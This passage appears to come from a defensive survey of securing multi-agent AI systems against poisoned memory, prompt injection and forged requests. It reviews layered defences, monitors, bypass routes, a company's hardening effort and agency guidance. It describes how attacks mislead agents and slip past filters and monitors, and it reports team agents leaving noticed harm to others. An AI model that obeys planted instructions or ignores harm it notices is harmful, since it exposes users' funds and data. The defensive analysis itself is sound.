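*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) shows why deleting poisoned memories may not be enough. In one case, an agent had to identify a button on a web page, but several poisoned memories gave the wrong label. Methods that deleted those memories still left the agent with the wrong answer. The paper's method cancelled the steps that depended on them, looked up the page again and rebuilt the memories, which corrected the answer. One case can't show how often this works, but the invoice team has a similar problem, since deleting the false number wouldn't restore the right one.

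*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes software that repairs memory gradually by weakening suspicious records and strengthening sound ones. In a test where collaborating agents received malicious information, the task success rate was 93%, but agents can complete a task while false information remains in memory. Gradual weakening suits general knowledge better than bank details, which have to be right before the next payment.

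Better record-keeping makes tracing easier. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that stores the writer, source and history of each entry. They created 50 chains, each four steps deep, in which each record derived from the one before. The service reconstructed all 50 with the right writers. The test didn't involve an attack, and some of the researchers work for the company behind the service.

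They also found a fault that could block a repair. The service rejected new entries that closely resembled existing ones without first checking whether the two contradicted each other, so it might reject a correction that differs from the false record only in the account number. During the study, the operator fixed another fault that let an agent retrieve some records outside its permitted group if it had their IDs.

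Deleted information can also come back. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents that share a memory, found no method that consistently stayed useful while preventing both unauthorised access and the recovery of deleted information. The invoice team would be safer keeping a visible entry that marks the account number as false than deleting the number, because a copy could resurface.

### When every agent leaves the problem to another

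Monitoring and recovery both depend on someone acting when something looks wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams often don't, a pattern they call diffusion of responsibility. The term comes from social psychology, where researchers found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

In the sepsis task, software built by a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more cases than software built by a team, averaged over five Claude models. The difference shrank to about 4 points when the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the software, found a harmful result and tried to fix it. This statistical adjustment doesn't prove cause, but the result fits the explanation well.

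Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to fix any part of the system, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Publishing a safety specification raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32. The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead. It made agents more cautious in their own parts of the job, but they didn't test the whole system or discover harm more often.

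The effect varied by task. When agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the team's safety score was lower than the single agent's by only 3 points with Claude Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on this task.

The study had no attacker. All the agents were cooperative, and the prompts labelled "redteam" in a further task, writing consulting proposals, only told the agents to put business first. The results suggest that a company shouldn't count on an agent to raise a problem just because it was in a position to notice one, but they don't show that a safety lead would catch a forged email.

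A safety lead could also create a new risk. In the study, the lead could change any file in the project. In the invoice team, an agent with that much authority would be an obvious target, and misleading it would do more damage than misleading the mail reader. The company could instead let the lead pause any change or payment and call a clerk, but not edit records or move money.

The company could test this arrangement fairly easily by sending forged requests with visible warning signs to a copy of the team, with and without a safety lead. It could then count how often an agent noticed the signs and how often the payment stopped.

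## Combining the defences in a company's system

A company that tests its invoice team with forged requests will probably find that every defence misses some of them. It can use several defences at once, so an email that gets past a filter still has to get past a limit on payments. Security engineers call this layered defence, or defence in depth. Most of the tests described so far covered one defence at a time, so it is hard to predict from them how well several would work together.

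### A test of four defences together

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tests four defences on a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. A coordinator divides the work among specialists that retrieve companies' official filings, run calculations, analyse the results, check them against regulations and write the output. The attacker can control something the agents read, but not the agents themselves.

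The researchers defined 14 kinds of attack and wrote 50 attack texts for each. An attempt counted as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role, such as leaking data or bypassing a compliance check. They tested each kind of attack on three models and reported the highest of the three success rates.

At first, the only protection was a set of instructions in the agents' prompts, and 31.2% of attempts succeeded. Paul and Nandy then added four defences:

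- signed messages, with a record of which agents had contributed to each one
- filters on everything that enters or leaves an agent
- tool access limited to each agent's role
- a monitor that looks for unusual patterns of communication

The table shows how often attacks succeeded, grouped by where they entered the team. The last column is an average over the 14 kinds of attack, calculated from the other columns.

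| Defence | User's request | Tool results | Messages between agents | Coordinator's handling of tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Limited tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

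Each defence on its own left at least one group of attacks almost as successful as before, so the case for combining them looks strong. Limited tool access had the smallest effect on the average, although it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. A misled agent could still do harm with the tools it was allowed to use.

Paul and Nandy give the combined success rate as 4.2%, but their own table gives 3.2%. The four groups contain three, four, four and three kinds of attack, so the average is

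(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2

The same calculation reproduces the reported 31.2% for prompts only, so a different weighting doesn't explain the gap. Some of the percentages also don't match a whole number of attempts. For example, 1.2% of the message group's 200 attempts is 2.4. The gap between 3.2% and 4.2% is only about seven successes in 700 attempts, so it hardly changes the conclusion, but the decimals aren't very reliable.

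The result for signed messages is harder to accept. Signing supposedly cut successful attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, because an attacker can't forge a valid signature. But in these attacks, the next agent is misled by a compromised agent, whose software signs its messages correctly. The testers may have inserted the hostile messages themselves, without signatures, in which case the check would reject them easily. Or the receiving agents may have used the attached record of contributors to reject messages based on outside content. Paul and Nandy don't provide enough detail to tell.

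The explanation also covers only three of the four kinds of attack in the group. If the fourth, which relies on overlong messages, had kept its original success rate of 28%, the group's average could not have fallen below 7%. A company shouldn't expect signatures alone to give it this much protection.

The test also has two general weaknesses. It used models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and newer models resist many attacks without added defences. The researchers also revised the attack texts to get past the instructions in the agents' prompts, but not to get past the four defences. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defences might succeed more often.

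The defences added little delay. Signing took 3 milliseconds per message and filtering took 12, so a job with 15 messages took 225 milliseconds longer, an increase of 4.7%. Messages don't wait for the monitor, so it added no delay, but a fast action, such as a payment, could finish before the monitor raises an alarm.

False alarms may cost more than the delay. The filter's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages, the share of jobs with at least one false alarm would be

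1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 0.29

Paul and Nandy don't report how many ordinary jobs the team completed with the defences on, so their results don't show whether a company could use all four and still get its work done.

### Why the layers' error rates can't just be multiplied

Suppose the company puts two filters in front of the mail reader, and each misses 10% of hostile emails. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 1% of hostile emails will get past both. As with agents that all rely on one summary, this is correct only if the second filter is as good at catching the emails that the first one missed as it is at catching the others. In general,

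share that gets past both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the first filter misses 10% of malicious emails and the second misses half of those, 5% get through. If the second misses all of them, 10% get through and the second filter adds nothing. If it catches all of them, none get through, which is better than the result of multiplying the two filters' overall miss rates.

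Filters are likely to miss the same hostile emails because some are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90% of hostile emails contain a crude planted instruction and 10% contain only a plausible lie, and a company uses two filters that both catch every crude instruction and miss every lie. Each filter then misses 10% of hostile emails, and so do the two together. If attackers switched entirely to lies, both filters would miss every hostile email. The error rate measured for a layer of defence therefore depends on the attacks used in the test as well as on the layer.

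Paul and Nandy's figures allow a rough check of the multiplication rule. For attacks on the coordinator's handling of tasks, multiplying the effects of the four separate defences gives

28% × (18/28) × (22/28) × (16/28) × (4.5/28) ≈ 1.3%

| Where the attack entered | Predicted by multiplying | Reported for all four |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 2.2% | 1.2% |
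| Coordinator's handling of tasks | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The combination did better than predicted in three groups and worse in the fourth. Defences that work in different ways could well stop attacks that the others miss, since a filter looks for suspicious text while a limit on tools blocks an action whatever the text was. But the numbers are so small that chance could explain all four differences. In the fourth group, the prediction from multiplying is about two successful attacks in 150 attempts, and the reported rate works out to about five.

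Such calculations are less useful against an adaptive attacker, because the rates apply to a fixed collection of attacks. Even if only 1% of emails get past every layer, an attacker who keeps revising their emails needs only one to get through.

The best defence to add is one that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the others. The email-reading agent's training, a filter and a panel of reviewing agents may all depend on the text of the same email, so one convincing lie can get past all three. If the email claims to come from a supplier, a phone call to that supplier doesn't depend on the text, and a delay before the first payment leaves time to discover the fraud even if everyone has believed the email.

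### Routes that go around a layer

Multiplying error rates is also valid only if an attack has to pass through every layer, and in a team of agents it may be able to bypass some. Yang and colleagues warn that protecting one step "does not imply path closure", meaning an attacker may still reach the same goal another way. One attack can enter in a message, stay in shared memory and later gain authority when an agent delegates a task. Blocking one of those steps helps only if no other route leads to the payment.

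A thief who can't get a false account number past the mail filter could put it in an attached invoice that a different agent reads. The thief could also persuade an employee to type it into the supplier database, or give it to a supplier's agent that exchanges messages with the company's coordinator. If 1% of attempts succeed by email and 20% succeed through attached invoices, a thief who knows this will send invoices. The thief's attempts will then succeed 20% of the time, even though the company's email defences stop 99% of the attacks they face.

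The company would be safer if it put its strictest checks on whatever enters the supplier database or goes to the bank. A false account number has to reach one of them before it can do any harm, so checks there also cover routes that the company hasn't thought of. The checks still have to apply to changes that people make by hand.

Yang and colleagues describe a defence by five things: the path it should interrupt, what it can observe, what it can change and when, what it has to trust, and what recovery remains possible if it fails. A company could fill this in for each of its layers. For a rule that holds any new account number until a clerk has confirmed it by phone, the answers might be:

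| Question | Answer for the invoice team |
|---|---|
| What path does it interrupt? | Any route by which a false number enters the supplier database |
| What can it observe? | The old number, the new one and the clerk's record of the call |
| What can it change, and when? | It can hold the new number before anyone uses it |
| What does it have to trust? | The phone number on file, the clerk, and software that allows no other way to edit the database |
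| What remains if it fails? | The old number, and a delay before the first payment to the new account |

Filling in the fourth row for every layer would show the company which layers depend on the same thing. For instance, if the filter, the monitor and the compliance checker all rely on the mail reader's summary, an attacker who misleads the mail reader gets past all three.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

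*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes how a healthcare technology company tried to secure nine agents it used daily. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that Shapira and colleagues used in their experiment with six agents. Maiti is an executive at the healthcare company Commure and also runs a technology firm, nFactor, so this is an insider's account.

Maiti designed four layers. The abstract describes them as implemented, but a later comparison of the system's versions lists the complete design as the goal of a migration still under way. The table compares the plan with the version of 9 March 2026.

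| What the layer controls | Planned | In place in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to other systems | Each agent runs in a sandbox, which keeps it from reaching the rest of the computer | Separate virtual machines, without the sandbox |
| Passwords and access keys | A separate program holds them, so the agent never sees them | Files on the agents' machines, with tighter permissions |
| Outgoing connections | Each agent can reach only the destinations on its list | Logging, and a filter on website names |
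| Outside text | Labels for untrusted text, and sender details that the software supplies | Written rules in the agents' instructions |

The first version, from 3 February, had no firewall and no restrictions on outgoing connections. The second, two weeks later, added a firewall and restricted access to the folders that held passwords. Maiti describes 90 days of hardening, but the dated events cover only 36, from 3 February to 11 March.

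On 11 March the company had another AI agent search all nine machines for faults, and it found four serious ones on three machines. One machine had 12 passwords and access keys in a file that ran at startup, and another had an exposed key to the service that supplied its language model. On two machines, any program could read the file in which the agent stored its passwords. The company fixed all four faults the same day. Two agents' working folders still had files with passwords or keys scattered through them when Maiti wrote, but these faults were less serious.

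Companies made security mistakes like these long before they had agents, but the mistakes matter more with agents because an agent that obeys a planted instruction can read the files on its own machine. A company considering graph-based monitors would benefit from checking its file permissions first.

The planned program for passwords and keys, part of the infrastructure layer, would prevent an attacker from stealing a key by misleading an agent. When an agent needs an outside service, it sends a request to this program, which adds the key and forwards the request. In the invoice team, though, a misled payment agent could still send a request to pay the thief, and the program would add the bank's key as usual. The company would still need a separate check on the account number.

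Maiti considers the rules about outside text the most brittle layer, because they work only if the model follows them. The other three layers are meant to limit the damage when it doesn't. This design is sensible, but in March the company had a simple version of the rules in place and was still working on the stronger layers.

Maiti also reviewed the eleven cases that Shapira and colleagues had documented and judged that the complete design covered nine of them. Maiti based this count on reasoning about which layer should stop which attack and doesn't report repeating the attacks, so it isn't a measured success rate.

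The agent that searched for faults was itself a risk because it could log in to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target in the company's system. The company limited the agent's permissions and recorded its actions in logs that the agent couldn't alter. Maiti suggests that a future version could replace the agent with ordinary scanning software, or use separate systems to find faults and fix them.

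### What governments advise

Governments have started to advise companies specifically on AI agents. The main joint document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency and a co-author, announced it on 1 May.

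The agencies' firmest advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access. Taken literally, this advice would stop the invoice team from editing bank details or making payments. The agencies also suggest asking whether a simpler solution would do, or whether the company needs the task done at all.

But the same agencies say that a person should approve in advance any action with serious consequences, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This seems to mean that a company should start small and expand slowly. The invoice team could begin by preparing changes and payments for employees to carry out. The company might later let it pay small invoices to accounts that haven't changed for years.

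One of the agencies' hypothetical examples resembles the invoice team. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust what it reports. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies call this a confused deputy, which is Hardy's term.

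The agencies' recommendations include most of the defences in earlier sections. They advise companies to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, sign commands, limit permissions and set expiry times on delegated authority. They also advise companies to filter inputs, keep logs that agents can't alter, and be able to return to an earlier version. They expect filters only to "partially mitigate" common risks.

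ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend trust scores and redundant agents that check one another's outputs, but these would do little against the forged email, for the reasons given in earlier sections. Their advice to check important facts against several sources suits the invoice team better, as long as the sources are independent. The guidance contains no figures on how well any of these measures work, so a company with a limited budget can't use it to decide which to buy first.

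### NIST and OWASP

NIST, the US standards institute, has spent much of 2026 gathering information and defining terms. In January its centre for AI standards, CAISI (2026), asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, which it said might be vulnerable to hijacking. NIST planned to use the responses for "voluntary guidelines". *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, has since summarised the responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is part of a continuing NIST series on how to identify agents.

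A fuller document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), came out as a draft in November. It classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes ways to reduce the harm. The draft concentrates on agentic systems and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It is meant to give the writers of later standards a common vocabulary, which would help because researchers don't yet agree on what counts as a successful attack.

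*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents break their operators' rules. Its definition of an incident covers only actions that nobody told the agent to take. This excludes cases where an agent obeys an outsider's planted instruction, although the document is easy to mistake for advice on that problem.

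OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, takes a more practical approach. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced its list for agents in December 2025:

1. an attacker changing an agent's goal
2. misuse of tools
3. abuse of identity and privileges
4. compromised components from suppliers
5. unexpected execution of code
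6. poisoned memory and context
7. insecure messages between agents
8. failures that cascade from one agent to another
9. people trusting agents too much
10. agents that go rogue

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks "are not theoretical". In their announcement, they give a named case for six of the ten, including EchoLeak for the first. They give none for insecure messages or cascading failures, the two risks most specific to teams of agents. This is consistent with the public record, where attacks on single agents are much better documented than attacks on teams.

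The list also introduces the principle of "least agency". Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's summary, explains it as giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, limited task requires. It limits how much an agent may decide alone, whereas least privilege limits what the agent can access. For example, the invoice team's payment agent needs access to the bank but not the freedom to choose which invoices to pay.

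Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 sets of security guidance against 193 threats to teams of agents. The OWASP initiative behind the Top 10 scored highest, with 65.3%. That is probably the share of available points it earned, not the share of threats it covered, because the study reports that no guidance covered most of the threats in any category. The threat list is a weak basis for comparison, since the researchers drafted it with generative AI. The results are slight evidence that OWASP's work is the most complete, and somewhat better evidence that all the guidance has gaps.

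### Where the advice agrees and what is binding

The joint guidance and OWASP's list both start from the assumption that some attacks will get through, and both advise companies to restrict what an agent can do, give agents secure identities and protect the messages between them. The main difference is that the government agencies also advise companies on which tasks to give to agents, whereas OWASP sets out what can go wrong with whatever agents a company has chosen to build. NIST's draft doesn't yet go as far as either, because it mainly supplies definitions for later guidance.

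None of this guidance is binding in itself. The government agencies say theirs is general and isn't legal advice. NIST's guidelines will be voluntary. OWASP can't enforce its list, but the list has influence in other ways. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, for instance, uses it to promote one of the company's products, so buyers may increasingly see it as a checklist.

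Older laws bind companies, whatever software they use. Maiti's agents worked at a company subject to HIPAA, the American law on health information. HIPAA's security rule requires the company to control who or what can see patients' electronic records, and to log activity in the systems that hold them. If an agent discloses those records to an outsider, the company has to notify the people affected within 60 days, even if the agent was following an instruction in an email.
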